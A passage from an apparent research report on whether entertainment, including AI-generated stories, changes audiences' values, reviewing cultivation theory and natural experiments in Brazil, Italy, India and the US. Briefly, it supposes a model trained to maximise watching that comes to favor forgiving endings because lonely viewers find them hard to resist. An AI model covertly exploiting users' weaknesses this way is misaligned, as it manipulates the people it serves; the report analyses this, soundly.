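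Kommers and Holtzman say that supposedly lowbrow work can matter a great deal to people, even when AI made it, so none of this requires highbrow taste. They also think that large audiences will accept difficult material, and cite *Adolescence*, a popular 2025 Netflix series about a family whose 13-year-old son is accused of murder.

Ambiguity may also affect whether a story can shift the values of a whole population. Viewers of the Bilibili film argued over whether the historian should lie. If half of them became more committed to honesty and half less, the average would not change, even if they had all thought hard about the question. A drama with one obvious lesson is more likely to push everyone in the same direction. Researchers who measured ambiguity to judge the quality of stories might therefore also learn which ones are most likely to cause drift.

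Kommers and Holtzman take seriously the objection that personalised meaning could fragment society. The QAnon conspiracy theory, for example, found significance in banal events. They accept that a society needs stories its members know they share, and that making AI entertainment more meaningful to each person could leave fewer of those stories. They respond more firmly to people who would leave everything to individual choice, arguing that platforms always promote some content over other content, and will probably choose what to promote based on profit if nobody sets a better standard.

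Thickness is a good way to judge what a story adds to someone's life, but it doesn't settle whether the story's influence is legitimate. A challenging, ambiguous drama that people remember fondly for years could still make them more contemptuous of the poor, and a government could secretly commission such a drama.

### When does a story manipulate its audience?

Simon describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them. Jones and Bergen use "persuasion" more broadly, for any influence that appeals to a person's thinking in a way they could in principle resist. They call it rational if it openly uses reason and evidence, and manipulative if it covertly exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) also focus on harm from the process of persuasion, which can occur even when the conclusion is true.

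These definitions usually assume that manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. Applied strictly to fiction, that standard would classify nearly every good story as manipulative, because stories make people feel things before they have thought about them. A more workable test is whether viewers have the facts they need to reason about the influence afterwards.

*Uncle Tom's Cabin* persuaded readers through emotion without manipulating them. Its moral was open. At the end of the novel, Stowe told readers directly what she wanted from them, and in 1853 she published a second book documenting the facts behind the story. Southern writers replied with novels that defended slavery. Readers who felt pity first could still ask whether real slave owners separated families, and find out that they did.

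A public-health soap opera is less clear. Suppose that a health ministry pays for a serial in which the most popular character puts off an HIV test for weeks, finally takes it and gets treatment in time. The ministry is using viewers' affection for a character to change what they do. But the reasons for taking a test are good ones, and the plot shows them. If the credits name the ministry, there is little to object to. If they don't, one could show the serial to two groups, tell only one of them who paid and why, and compare how many people in each get tested. If the effect survives disclosure, it didn't depend on hiding anything. If it disappears, the ministry was relying on viewers' ignorance, even though it meant well. (Disclosure might also just make the serial less fun, so the researchers would have to ask about that.)

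The CIA's *Animal Farm* had an obvious political message, so viewers could reason about tyranny, but they didn't know who had paid for the film. Orwell's book ends with the animals unable to tell the pigs from the humans, while the film ends with a revolt. Someone who knew about the CIA's money might well have asked why the ending was changed. By Jones and Bergen's definitions, creating a false belief is deception, and deception is a kind of manipulation. Leaving people to think the film was independent would therefore be manipulation, even if every viewer was right to oppose Stalinism. The main difference between the film and a properly credited soap opera is disclosure, since both sponsors wanted to change minds and both may have believed they were doing good.

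The hardest case is a model whose stories lean one way by accident. Suppose its characters nearly always forgive the relatives who wronged them, though neither the developer nor the users asked for this. There is no intention to hide, but each story looks normal, and viewers can't adjust for a lean they don't know about.

Jones and Bergen describe two ways to define deception by AI without settling whether a model has intentions, and both also apply to manipulation. One is to look only at the effect on people. The other is to ask why the model behaves as it does. If a model picked up its forgiving endings from the text it was trained on, they are a habit, and "manipulation" seems the wrong word. But if developers trained it to keep people watching, and it came to favor forgiving endings because lonely viewers found them hard to resist, the endings exploit a human weakness. That is much closer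 to manipulation, even though nobody planned it. Responsibility can also change over time, because the model's lean toward forgiving endings is no longer an accident once the developer has measured it and decided to leave it in.

Concentration of authorship can be a problem even if no single story is manipulative. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, quotes researchers who found that AI raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did. They think persuasive AI could consolidate influence among people who are already powerful, but that cheap access to it could also help small charities and grassroots activists compete. AI could have either effect in fiction too. An amateur theatre group can now make an animated film that used to need a studio, which adds to the range of stories, but if ten thousand groups let the same model write their plots, the range may hardly grow. Southern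 novelists could answer Stowe because she was one author with a known position, whereas a tendency shared by thousands of titles under different names is much harder to answer.

Some philosophers judge influence by what people think of it later. According to Jones and Bergen, people who have been rationally persuaded understand why they changed their minds and endorse the result, while people who have been manipulated feel "played". This test is less reliable for changes in values, because viewers judge the change by the values they hold at the time. A woman who wants four children might be dismayed to hear that a year of dramas will make her want only two, yet be grateful for the change afterward, and it isn't clear which opinion should count. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, warns that AI persuasion could entrench preferences that people would not have reached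 through better reflection. A fairer test would be to tell her that the dramas favored small families, show her equally good ones that favored large families, and ask her again a few months later. If she still wanted two children, it would be hard to say that she had been wronged.

### The questions in dispute

Four factual questions divide people who expect little effect from people who are worried.

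| Question | If the effect is small | If the worry is right |
|---|---|---|
| Does exposure change values? | Viewers mostly pick stories that suit the values they already have | Heavy viewers' values move towards those in the stories, even among people who came for something else |
| Do changes last and add up? | Each shift fades quickly, and the hundredth episode adds almost nothing | Regular viewing keeps renewing the shift, or friends and habits hold it in place |
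| Does AI authorship matter? | AI stories vary about as much as human ones and affect people no more | Stories from a few models lean the same way, so their leans don't cancel |
| Could anyone tell? | Researchers could detect a shift big enough to matter and trace it to its source | A shift of 0.1 SD looks like any other social trend, and too few people avoid the stories to form a comparison group |

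Someone who sees AI stories as ordinary culture can accept any answer to the first two questions but needs reassuring answers to the others. Novels like Stowe's changed people's values in public, where critics could attack the books and other novelists could reply. If AI stories share a slant that nobody can detect, nobody can criticize or answer it.

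## Do heavy viewers come to see the world as television shows it?

In the late 1960s George Gerbner, a communication researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, began recording American television drama and comparing its content with viewers' beliefs. He developed cultivation theory, which holds that long, heavy exposure to television shifts viewers' picture of the world towards the one it shows. Hundreds of studies have since tested the theory, and they are the largest body of evidence on whether entertainment can change people's views without arguing for anything.

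Gerbner thought the usual experiment, which measures people before and after one message, would miss the effect he was looking for. People watch television differently at home than in a laboratory, and television might work mostly by keeping their views as they are.

### Counting violence, then asking about it

The method starts with the programmes. Gerbner, Gross and colleagues (1980, *Violence Profile No. 11*) recorded a week of network drama each year, usually in the autumn, and had collected 1,674 programmes by 1979. They trained 12 to 16 coders for about four weeks, and two pairs of coders scored each programme independently. The coders counted only physical force that hurt or killed someone or credibly threatened to, not insults or idle threats. They also counted slapstick and accidents written into the plot, because those also show who gets hurt. By this measure, 80% of the programmes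 contained violence. Evening drama had about five violent acts an hour, and weekend children's programmes had nearly 18.

The next step is to find where television differs from reality. In evening drama from 1969 to 1976, 64% of major characters committed violence, suffered it, or did both. Official figures for 1970 showed about 0.3 violent crimes per 100 Americans. The researchers then asked people whether their chances of being involved in some kind of violence in any given week were about one in ten or about one in a hundred. They called "one in ten" the television answer because it is closer to life on the screen. The question didn't mention television, and people answered a separate question about how many hours they watched.

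Finally, the researchers subtract the percentage of light viewers who give the television answer from the percentage of heavy viewers who do. Light viewers typically watched less than two hours a day and heavy viewers four or more. In a 1979 national survey, this difference depended on income. Among people with low incomes, 84% of both light and heavy viewers gave the television answer, so the difference was zero. Among people with high incomes, 62% of light viewers and close to 84% of heavy viewers gave it.

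Neither answer was accurate, though. The highest crime rate that Gerbner and colleagues cite is 3.3 victims a year per 100 people over the age of 12, or about one person in 1,600 in an average week. Even "one in a hundred" is about 16 times that. Some people may also have counted a shove in a bar as violence. Researchers can use the question to compare how dangerous people think life is, but it is a poor measure of how wrong they are.

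A change in an estimate like this, which could be checked against statistics, is called a first-order effect, while a change in an attitude or a value is a second-order effect. One measure of second-order effects is the "Mean World Index", which Gerbner and colleagues built from three questions about whether most people are fair, helpful and trustworthy. No official figure can answer those questions, so researchers infer the television answer from what happens in the stories. Another index used questions about whether women should stay at home, whether a wife should work if her husband can support her, whether men are better suited to politics, and whether the respondent would vote for a qualified woman for president. This index comes closest to measuring a value because it covers several parts of life.

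### Mainstreaming and resonance

The link between heavy viewing and attitudes varied by group. In most groups, people who watched more television gave more sexist answers. Non-white respondents scored higher on the sexism index as a group, but those who watched more gave slightly less sexist answers. Similarly, white heavy viewers trusted people less than white light viewers did. Non-white respondents were less trusting overall, but the heavy viewers among them trusted people more than the light viewers did.

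Gerbner used the term "mainstreaming" to describe heavy viewers from different backgrounds holding more similar views than light viewers do. This could happen without any change in the national average, if one group's average rose as another's fell.

He used a second idea, resonance, for cases where television has more influence because it matches a person's own life. The 1979 survey asked people whether they agreed with the false claim that the elderly are more likely than any other age group to be victims of violent crime. Among people over 55, heavy viewers were 13 percentage points more likely than light viewers to agree, but among people under 30 they were 3 points less likely. The correlation between viewing and a five-question index of fear and perceived danger was also higher for city dwellers with low incomes (.26), who probably lived with more crime, than for those with high incomes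 (.05).

Mainstreaming and resonance are each reasonable ideas, but together they can explain almost any result. On the question about weekly risk, light and heavy viewers with low incomes did not differ, which Gerbner and colleagues took as a sign of mainstreaming. On the index, which included the same question, low-income city dwellers showed the strongest relationship with viewing, which they took as resonance. A fair test would require researchers to specify in advance which groups should converge and which should react most strongly. Mainstreaming does clearly predict that answers should differ less between groups among heavy viewers than among light viewers. But this can also happen because a group in which 84% already give the television answer has little room to move further.

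### A correlation of about .1

The most complete summary of this research is *Television, Continuity, and Change*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Erik Hermann, Michael Morgan and James Shanahan. They pooled 3,842 effect sizes from 406 independent samples, going back to the 1970s, and found an average correlation of .107 between how much television people watch and how closely their answers match the world it shows. An earlier meta-analysis by Morgan and Shanahan, in *Two Decades of Cultivation Research*, found an average correlation of .09.

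Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in people's answers that goes with viewing, which is only about 1.1%. Comparing two groups makes the number easier to picture. If half of the people are heavy viewers and half are light viewers, a correlation *r* corresponds to a gap between their averages of

*d* = 2*r* ÷ √(1 − *r*²) = 0.214 ÷ 0.994 ≈ 0.22 SD.

A randomly chosen heavy viewer would be closer to the television answer than a randomly chosen light viewer about 56% of the time. If television caused the whole gap, and the light half of the population started watching as much as the heavy half, the national average would move by about 0.11 standard deviations. An effect of this size is small for any one viewer but could matter across a country.

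The true effect could be larger than .107. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research* points out that light viewers have also seen a great deal of television over the years, so comparing them with heavy viewers captures only part of its effect. If most of the effect came from the first hour a day, people who watched one hour and people who watched five would give much the same answers. But this possibility isn't evidence that the effect is larger.

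The .107 figure may also be too high. Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan found larger effects in smaller samples, as one would expect if researchers with small samples tended to publish only when they found an effect. Pooling 406 samples removes most of the random error, but not a bias that the studies share.

The average stayed stable over five decades and varied fairly little across many features of the studies, so effects on attitudes and values are probably not much smaller than effects on estimates of facts. Gerbner's own surveys support this. Before any adjustment, viewing correlated at .12 with the Mean World Index and at .16 with the index about violence, which mixed estimates of facts with personal fear. But most second-order questions are about fear, trust or the treatment of criminals, and people can change their answers to those without changing their values. There is therefore much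 less evidence about lasting values than the number of studies suggests.

The relationship between the two kinds of effect is also unclear. The original idea was that people first absorb a wrong picture of the facts and then draw conclusions from it. For example, someone who overestimates crime would come to distrust strangers. Researchers have never clearly shown that sequence.

*Cultivation and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023) applied the theory to social media. It pooled 460 effect sizes from 66 samples and found an average correlation of .123, equivalent to a difference of about 0.25 SD between two equal-sized groups. The correlation was higher in younger samples and in Asian ones, and lower in studies that measured active use. It was also higher for exposure to a specific kind of content than for social media use in general. In television research, by contrast, total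 viewing predicts people's answers better than viewing of a single genre does, although the gap has narrowed over time.

### Does television cause the difference?

These figures describe how heavy viewers differ from light viewers, but something other than television could have caused the difference. Suppose 1,000 people live in a dangerous district and 1,000 in a safe one, and television has no effect on any of them. In the dangerous district, 60% of people stay in and watch a lot of television, and 70% are afraid to walk alone at night, however much they watch. In the safe district, both figures are 30%. A survey that combined the districts would find that 57% of heavy viewers and 45% of light viewers were afraid, a 12-point gap that television didn't cause.

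Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald tested for this in Toronto in 1979. Jamieson and Romer (2014), in *Violence in Popular U.S. Prime Time TV Dramas*, report that heavy viewing no longer predicted fear once Doob and Macdonald accounted for crime in each person's neighbourhood. Gerbner and colleagues replied that the link had been strongest among people in high-crime parts of the city. They attributed this to resonance, in which people get a "double dose" of the same message from their surroundings and from television.

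The reply is partly convincing. If neighbourhood crime explained everything, heavy and light viewers in the same neighbourhood would be equally afraid. But one neighbourhood can contain both quiet and dangerous streets, and the people on the dangerous ones may watch the most television. *Television News and the Cultivation of Fear of Crime* (Romer, Jamieson and Aday, 2003) used national surveys and a survey of more than 2,300 Philadelphia residents, and found that people who watched local television news were more afraid of crime regardless of the local crime rate. So local crime doesn't explain every link between viewing and fear, though this finding is about news, which is supposed to be true, unlike drama.

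Michael Hughes and Paul Hirsch made a broader criticism in 1980 and 1981. They reanalysed the national surveys that Gerbner had used and found that the effects disappeared when they adjusted for several viewer characteristics at once. Gerbner's team had often adjusted for only one at a time, which isn't enough because a heavy viewer may be poorer, older and less educated than a light viewer, and each of these could separately make a person less trusting.

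Gerbner and colleagues accepted that the overall link between viewing and alienation seemed to vanish after these adjustments, but argued that an average of zero could hide real effects in some groups. Among people who had been to college, the correlation was still .14 after eight adjustments. But that group had only about 240 people, so the margin of error runs from roughly .01 to .26, and anyone who checks enough subgroups will find one with a significant result. Their stronger evidence came from the 1979 survey of more than 5,000 adults. The correlation between viewing and the five-question index was still .10, down from .16, after they adjusted for seven characteristics together. However, they could adjust only for what the survey measured, and a standard survey misses some things that might make someone both anxious and fond of television, such as a long illness.

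Fear might also lead people to watch more television, either because they stay at home or because they like crime dramas in which the police win. Gerbner's team tested for this with a panel study of 349 pupils at a New Jersey school. Those who watched more television in one year were more fearful and mistrustful in the next, even after the researchers allowed for their earlier answers, IQ and parents' social class. But pupils who were more fearful and mistrustful also went on to watch more television.

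Gerbner and colleagues were right that both results can be true. If so, each effect would strengthen the other, and researchers using a survey taken at one moment would attribute to television some of the fear that led people to watch it. The panel also gave some support to mainstreaming, though that finding is based on about 70 boys. Boys who started with little fear became more afraid if they watched a lot, while fearful boys who watched a lot became less afraid. Knowing whether viewing or fear came first doesn't prove that one caused the other, because something like a divorce in the family could make a child watch more television this year and trust people less the next.

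Jamieson and Romer avoided the question of who watches by comparing years instead of people. They coded 475 hours of popular American dramas broadcast between 1972 and 2010. Violence in these shows fell from 6.5 sequences an hour in 1972 to 1.4 in 1996, then rose to 3.7 by 2010. For 25 of those years, they also had the percentage of Americans who told the polling company Gallup that they would be afraid to walk alone at night somewhere near home. They removed the long-term trends from both series and tested whether the public was unusually fearful in years when television was unusually violent. The make-up of the population barely changes from one year to the next, so it couldn't easily explain a match.

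After Jamieson and Romer adjusted for the national crime rate and people's impressions of local crime, each additional violent sequence per hour was associated with a rise of about one percentage point in the share of people who were afraid. That supports Gerbner, but the evidence is fragile. There were only 25 data points, and before those adjustments the correlation was .22, which could easily be due to chance. Jamieson and Romer compared violence and fear in the same year, so they couldn't show that the violence came first. They think only controlled experiments with long exposure could settle whether violent drama causes fear.

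They also found that the real crime rate predicted whether people thought local crime was rising, but violent drama didn't. Viewers seem to have kept a reasonable idea of the facts while their feelings changed with the stories. If so, drama can affect how people feel without first changing what they believe. Asking viewers of AI dramas only about facts would then miss this effect, and correcting their facts would not help.

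The link between viewing and people's outlook is real but small. Television probably causes some of it, but how much is unknown. Treating the full 0.22 SD as the effect of watching television would be a mistake, and these studies can't show that the causal part is as large as 0.1 SD.

### Would the theory apply to AI entertainment?

Gerbner developed the theory when three networks dominated American television. He argued that most people watched at set times, whatever was on, and that programmes followed a few formulas, so almost everyone received the same messages. He could therefore measure exposure in hours without asking which shows people had seen.

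Cable and satellite gave viewers far more choice. By the early 21st century, six broadcast networks together attracted barely 60% of the evening audience. But the Museum of Broadcast Communications argues that cultivation doesn't weaken if the new channels carry the same kinds of stories, and that many of them did. In *Cultivation Theory*, Callanan and Rosenberger (2017) argue that media mergers left audiences with more to watch but less variety in its messages. They report that 50 companies produced 90% of American media in 1983, and only six did by 2011.

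AI entertainment could make heavy users' views of the world more alike or less alike. The theory still fits China's AI short dramas fairly well, because millions of people watch the same hits. It fits chatbot characters much less well, since each user has a different conversation, and it would have the same problem with films generated for one person. If the system learned what each person already liked and gave them more of it, heavy users' views would grow further apart.

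But personalised stories can still share a bias if the same model writes them all. If a few models wrote most of what people watched, viewers could again receive the shared messages that Gerbner assumed, provided the stories were alike in their values as well as their style.

These possibilities predict different results, which the invented figures below illustrate. Suppose that light users of AI entertainment are split equally between the countryside and cities, and that 30% of those in the countryside and 70% of those in cities prefer small families.

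| What the stories do | Heavy users, countryside | Heavy users, cities | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have no influence | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Lean towards small families for everyone | 40% | 76% | 58% |
| Draw both groups towards a middle view | 45% | 55% | 50% |
| Give each group more of what it likes | 20% | 80% | 50% |

Anyone who looked only at the average would miss the last two patterns. To detect them, researchers would need to compare the gap between groups among heavy users with the same gap among light users. They would then need to rule out that people with unusual views use AI entertainment more, or less, than others.

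The average correlation for social media is at least as high as television's, which is some evidence that cultivation can happen without a shared schedule. But the results are hard to interpret, because the higher correlations for specific kinds of content could mean either that the content changes people or that people seek out content they agree with. The second explanation is more likely with a personalised feed than it was with three television networks. The lower correlations for active use might suggest that talking to a character changes people less than watching a drama does, but posting on social media is very different from talking to a fictional friend for two hours a day.

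Gerbner's first step would also be harder with AI entertainment. His team could record everything the networks showed in a week, but researchers cannot themselves record a story that a model writes for one user. They would need users to donate their histories or platforms to supply a random sample. Otherwise, they could ask people how many hours they spend with AI characters, but they could not tell which survey answers matched the world shown in the stories.

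## What happened when new television reached some places before others

Surveys of viewers can't easily separate the effect of television from the reasons people watch it. A randomised trial could, but researchers can't keep large numbers of people away from television for years. Broadcasters have occasionally created similar conditions by accident, when they reached some towns years before others. For a while, a family's access to a channel depended on where it lived and hardly at all on its tastes. A study that compares people whose exposure differed because of circumstances like these is called a natural experiment.

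### How staggered arrival can show cause

Suppose a channel reaches town A in 1980 and town B in 1990. In the late 1970s, 12 in every 100 women of childbearing age give birth each year in A, and 10 in B. By the late 1980s, the figures are 9.5 and 8. The estimated effect of the channel is the change in A minus the change in B:

(9.5 − 12) − (8 − 10) = −0.5 births per 100 women a year.

Comparing each town with its own past removes the effect of any permanent difference between the towns, such as religion. Subtracting B's change removes the effect of anything that happened in both towns, such as contraceptives becoming cheaper. In real studies, researchers do this for thousands of places at once, using a regression that gives each place and each year its own baseline.

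The main assumption is that births would have fallen equally in both towns without the channel. If the broadcaster went first to the towns that were modernising fastest, researchers would credit television with changes that would have happened anyway. They can't test the assumption directly, but they can check whether births followed the same trend in both towns before 1980. They must also assume that nothing else that could affect births, such as a road or a clinic, arrived in town A along with the channel.

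Other problems tend to make an effect look smaller. People in B may hear about the programmes from cousins in A. In a study with many arrival dates, towns that already have the channel serve as comparisons for towns that get it later, so if the effect is still growing in the early towns, the estimate will be too low. The method also measures the effect of being able to watch, averaged over everyone in town, including people who never watched.

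### Small families on Brazilian television

Brazilian women had 5.8 children on average in 1970 and 2.9 in 1991, although the government had no population policy and for a time banned advertisements for contraceptives. Over the same period, the share of households with a television rose from 8% to 81%. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) investigated whether soap operas contributed to the fall in births.

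One network, Rede Globo, made nearly all of Brazil's soap operas, or novelas, and people of every class watched the 8 pm one. The researchers coded 115 novelas from 1965 to 1999 and found that 72% of the leading female characters under 50 had no children and 21% had one. This pattern seems to have had a practical cause rather than being part of a campaign. In a 2008 draft of the paper, La Ferrara and colleagues explain that a typical plot revolved around four or five families, which had to be small to keep the number of characters manageable. Many of the novela writers did want to promote other ideas, such as women's independence, but the novelas did not explicitly discuss family planning.

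Globo's signal reached 4 of Brazil's 3,659 census areas in 1970, about 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. For their main analysis, La Ferrara and colleagues took a 5% sample of the 1991 census and used the ages of the children living with each woman to work out in which years since 1979 she had given birth. This gave them 2.1 million observations, one per woman per year. They then estimated how a woman's chance of giving birth changed when Globo arrived in her area, adjusting for her age, marital status, wealth and existing children, and for the education of the head of her household.

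A woman's chance of giving birth in a given year fell by 0.5 percentage points, from an average of about 9%. Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), a blog post about the published paper, quotes the paper's comparison of this drop to the effect of 1.6 more years of schooling. Over 35 childbearing years, the drop adds up to 0.175 fewer children per woman, or about one fewer child for every six women. That is roughly 0.07 standard deviations, since the number of children per woman in the sample had a standard deviation of about 2.6. Globo explains about 7% of the total fall in fertility, according to Conversable Economist.

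Women under 25 hardly changed their behaviour. The fall was 0.9 points for women aged 25 to 34 and 0.7 for those aged 35 to 44, which suggests that women mostly stopped having children earlier rather than starting later. The fall was largest in poor and less educated households. Where the head of the household had never been to school, the estimated fall was 1.1 points, and it reached zero at about eight years of schooling.

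Globo reached the most developed regions first, so the decline in fertility could simply reflect richer, more urban places where families were already shrinking. But the governments of the time gave out broadcasting licences largely as political favours, and once La Ferrara and colleagues allowed for permanent differences between areas, recent changes in fertility did not predict where Globo went next. Fertility showed no extra decline in the ten years before the signal arrived, and it was no lower in places that were about to get Globo or in places whose neighbours had it. These checks make it hard to attribute the later decline to a trend that was already under way.

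Fertility, though, dropped as soon as the signal arrived and then stayed about the same distance below its expected level. If novelas had slowly changed what women valued, the gap should have widened for years. An immediate drop fits better with women already wanting to stop having children and now seeing that respectable people did. Couples may also have had less sex because they spent their evenings watching television.

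### Was it the novelas or just television?

Children's names are the most vivid evidence that the dramas themselves mattered. La Ferrara and colleagues obtained school records for pupils born around 1994 in 366 areas and checked whether the 20 most popular names in each area included the name of a main character from that year's novelas. The top 20 included such a name in 33% of the areas with Globo and 8.5% of those without. Novela characters tend to have unusual names, so coincidence is unlikely.

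This shows that parents watched closely and copied something they saw. But only 47 areas had no Globo signal, so the 8.5% represents just four places, and by 1994 these areas were probably unusual in other ways. When the researchers compared areas within the same state, the gap shrank from 24 points to 18. Naming a baby after a heroine is also a much smaller decision than choosing not to have a baby.

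A second test used SBT, Brazil's second most popular network, which relied on imported programmes, including Mexican and American soap operas. If television in general reduced births, SBT should have done so too. La Ferrara and colleagues found no significant effect, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out one as large as Globo's. In areas without Globo, SBT's arrival was associated with a fall of 0.4 points, with a margin of error of about 0.7 either way.

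The best evidence that the dramas' content mattered comes from differences between novelas. The fall in births was 0.45 points for most women but 0.75 for women within four years of the age of a leading female character in the previous year's novelas. The fall was also larger after years in which a heroine rose in society. A new road or clinic would not affect 35-year-olds more in the year after a novela with a 35-year-old heroine. Some of the age result might reflect Globo's larger effect on women over 25, if most heroines were over 25. Still, together with the names, these differences make a fairly strong case that content mattered.

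None of this shows whether women's values, perceived norms or factual beliefs changed, because the census did not ask about them.

### Quiz shows and votes in Italy

Silvio Berlusconi, the businessman who became Italy's prime minister in 1994, owned a television network long before he founded a political party. Italian law allowed private channels to broadcast only locally, so he had local stations show the same programmes at the same time. His network, later called Mediaset, reached about half the population by 1985 and 98% by the end of 1990. In the mid-1980s, light entertainment filled 63% of its airtime and films another 27%. The network showed no news until 1991. The state broadcaster, RAI, gave more than half its airtime to news and education.

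Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, examined whether places that got Mediaset early voted differently. Berlusconi announced his party, Forza Italia, only in December 1993, so there were no earlier Forza Italia votes to compare with later ones. The researchers relied on mountains instead. They used engineering software to calculate how strong Mediaset's signal was in each town in 1985, and how strong it would have been on flat land. The difference depends on accidents of terrain, such as a ridge between a town and the nearest transmitter. Their equation is

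vote share = *β* × signal + *γ* × signal on flat land + town characteristics + local baselines,

where *β* is the effect of interest. The local baselines restrict the comparison to towns in the same electoral district and the same labour market, and the town characteristics include altitude, ruggedness, income and education.

A Mediaset signal one standard deviation stronger in 1985 raised Forza Italia's share of the vote by 0.85 percentage points in 1994, and the effect lasted for five elections. In a 2018 manuscript of the paper, Durante and colleagues estimate that by 1990, towns reached before 1985 had received Mediaset for about seven years and the rest for about four, so the effect comes from roughly three extra years of exposure.

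| Election | Effect on Forza Italia's vote share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 0.85 |
| 1996 | 0.71 |
| 2001 | 0.83 |
| 2006 | 0.95 |
| 2008 | 1.02 |
| 2013 | 0.20 (not distinguishable from zero) |

In 2013 the same towns gave an extra 0.5 points to the Five Star Movement, a new populist party whose ideology was very different from Berlusconi's. Durante and colleagues conclude that early viewers had become more open to populists in general.

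Before the researchers restricted the comparison to nearby towns, the effect for 1994 was 3.7 points. About three-quarters of the raw difference therefore reflected where the towns were, and the remaining quarter might too. Three checks make that less likely. The 1985 signal did not predict support for any of the main political blocs in the five elections from 1976 to 1992. The effect was about the same, 0.88 points, in towns of under 10,000 people, which were too small for anyone to have targeted. It was 0.83 points when the researchers compared neighbouring towns that differed in reception but would have had similar signals on flat land. The basic finding looks solid, although towns with better reception were still slightly richer and better educated, and adjusting for income and schooling may not remove every related difference.

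### Who changed in Italy, and why?

Election surveys show that the effect came from the youngest and oldest people. A stronger signal raised the chance of voting for Forza Italia by 7.8 points among those who were under 10 in 1985 and by 9.8 points among those who were 55 or older. It had no clear effect on people in between. The survey estimates are less reliable than the town results, and their average is about three times as large, so the age pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers.

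The effect of three extra years of Mediaset could last for more than two decades through cohort replacement, because the children who had watched it reached voting age as the older viewers died. A trial of Mediaset on adults aged 25 to 54 would probably have found no effect.

Durante and colleagues point out that the young and the old watched the most television, but this is only part of the answer. A 2017 draft of their paper gives average viewing in 1983 as 3.1 hours a day for people aged 10 to 24 and 3.0 for those over 55. The teenagers watched as much as the pensioners but did not change, so something about age itself must matter as well.

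Loyalty to the channel seems to explain the effect on older viewers. Those with early access were 17 percentage points more likely to watch Mediaset's news once it began in 1991, and the news favoured Berlusconi. The quiz shows themselves may not have changed these viewers' politics at all, but they built an audience that stayed until the owner had a message to promote. Barnes feared companies would use likeable AI characters in the same way.

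Durante and colleagues propose that children watched light entertainment instead of reading, studying and socialising, which left them with weaker cognitive skills and less interest in public life. In tests taken in 2012, adults who had been under 10 in 1985 scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower in numeracy, and about a fifth of a standard deviation lower in literacy, for each standard deviation of signal strength. The literacy result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. These adults were also 15 percentage points less likely to be interested in politics and 10 percentage points less likely to belong to an association. Parties that did worse among educated and civic-minded voters gained the most from Mediaset. Berlusconi also used simpler language than his rivals.

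Estimates of the effect on skills differ in size. Among 1.36 million young men in military records, those who grew up with a strong signal also scored lower, but only by 0.02 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.05 when compared within local labour markets. The adult tests found a much bigger effect but covered just 4,598 people of all ages. The estimate from a much larger sample is usually closer to the truth, although these two tests measure different things.

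Angelucci and De Sio (2023) propose a different explanation in *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV*, that the programmes promoted particular values, which then affected people's politics. Using a 2006 election survey, they found that early access to Mediaset had changed people's value orientations, and had done so more strongly and reliably than it changed their political attitudes. Of the studies of new television discussed here, theirs comes closest to measuring values as this report defines them.

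If Durante and colleagues are right, any absorbing entertainment that keeps children from reading, including AI-generated entertainment, could have the same effect, whatever values its stories promote. If Angelucci and De Sio are right, those values matter, and a network with different values would have influenced voters differently. Researchers could test the two explanations by predicting from the programmes which values should change, then checking whether only those values did.

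Durante and colleagues found that people with early access to the new television were 6 points more likely to agree that politicians only want your vote and 4 points more likely to think that immigrants steal jobs. Their views on abortion, same-sex couples and unmarried couples did not clearly change. That counts against a general turn towards traditional values, though imported soap operas and quiz shows were unlikely to promote one anyway. We can learn little from these answers about whether viewers came to care more about money, fame or pleasure.

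Both explanations could be partly true. More direct measurements support the explanation based on lower skills, but it applies only to people who were children at the time. The explanation based on values relies on a single survey taken two decades after the channels arrived. Both also depend on early access being unrelated to anything else that shaped people's views, so a hidden difference between the towns would undermine both.

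### Is childhood the sensitive period?

Other studies of children suggest that the kind of programme matters more than television itself. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, cited by Durante and colleagues, used the uneven spread of television across American cities and found that access in the 1950s slightly raised children's later test scores. By contrast, Øystein Hernæs and colleagues used a natural experiment in Norway, much like the Italian one, and found that children who grew up with commercial entertainment channels did worse in military entry tests and were less likely to finish school.

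These studies measured skills, so they can't show whether children absorb values from television more readily than adults do. The Brazilian results show that adults can respond too. Among women aged 30 to 49, each year with Globo in their thirties reduced births more than twice as much as a year in their teens, as one would expect if women respond to a story when they face the same choice as its heroine. The effect is probably not limited to the young in general, though it may be for party loyalty, which people form early.

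### Cable in Indian villages and rags-to-riches shows in America

Studies that asked people about their attitudes can fill some of the gap left by the Brazilian census. In *The Power of TV*, Jensen and Oster (2009) followed 180 villages in rural India from 2001 to 2003, 21 of which got cable television during the survey. After cable arrived, women were less likely to accept that a husband may beat his wife or to prefer sons, and they reported more say in their own lives. Fertility fell and more children went to school. In a 2007 version of the paper, they compared some of the effects to about five extra years of education.

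Those are very large changes for a year or two of television. Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2019) reanalysed the data in *All you need is cable TV?* and could mostly reproduce the results. But they found no effect on uneducated women, whereas in Brazil the least educated households responded most. When they combined the survey questions to better fit theories of women's empowerment, the effect on tolerance of violence shrank and the effect on autonomy weakened. They also worried that the sample was too small, a reasonable concern when only 21 villages changed status. Women who have watched city families on television may also learn which answer an educated interviewer wants to hear before they change their minds.

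Eunji Kim's *Entertaining Beliefs in Economic Mobility* (2023) deals with the United States, which already had hundreds of channels. Kim, a political scientist, studied programmes in which ordinary people become rich through talent and hard work, and showed that they had become very common over two decades. In experiments, including some outside the laboratory, people who watched these programmes believed more strongly in the American Dream and were more likely to attribute wealth to a person's own efforts. Regular viewers in national surveys gave similar answers.

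Kim's work is useful because it compares one kind of entertainment with another, among viewers who have plenty to choose from. But the experiments only measured people soon after they watched, and the surveys have the same weakness as cultivation research, since people who already believe in hard work may enjoy watching it rewarded. The experiments and surveys support each other, but they don't show that years of viewing cause a lasting change. Also, the idea that poor Americans often become rich is a factual belief rather than a value.

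### The dispute over *16 and Pregnant*

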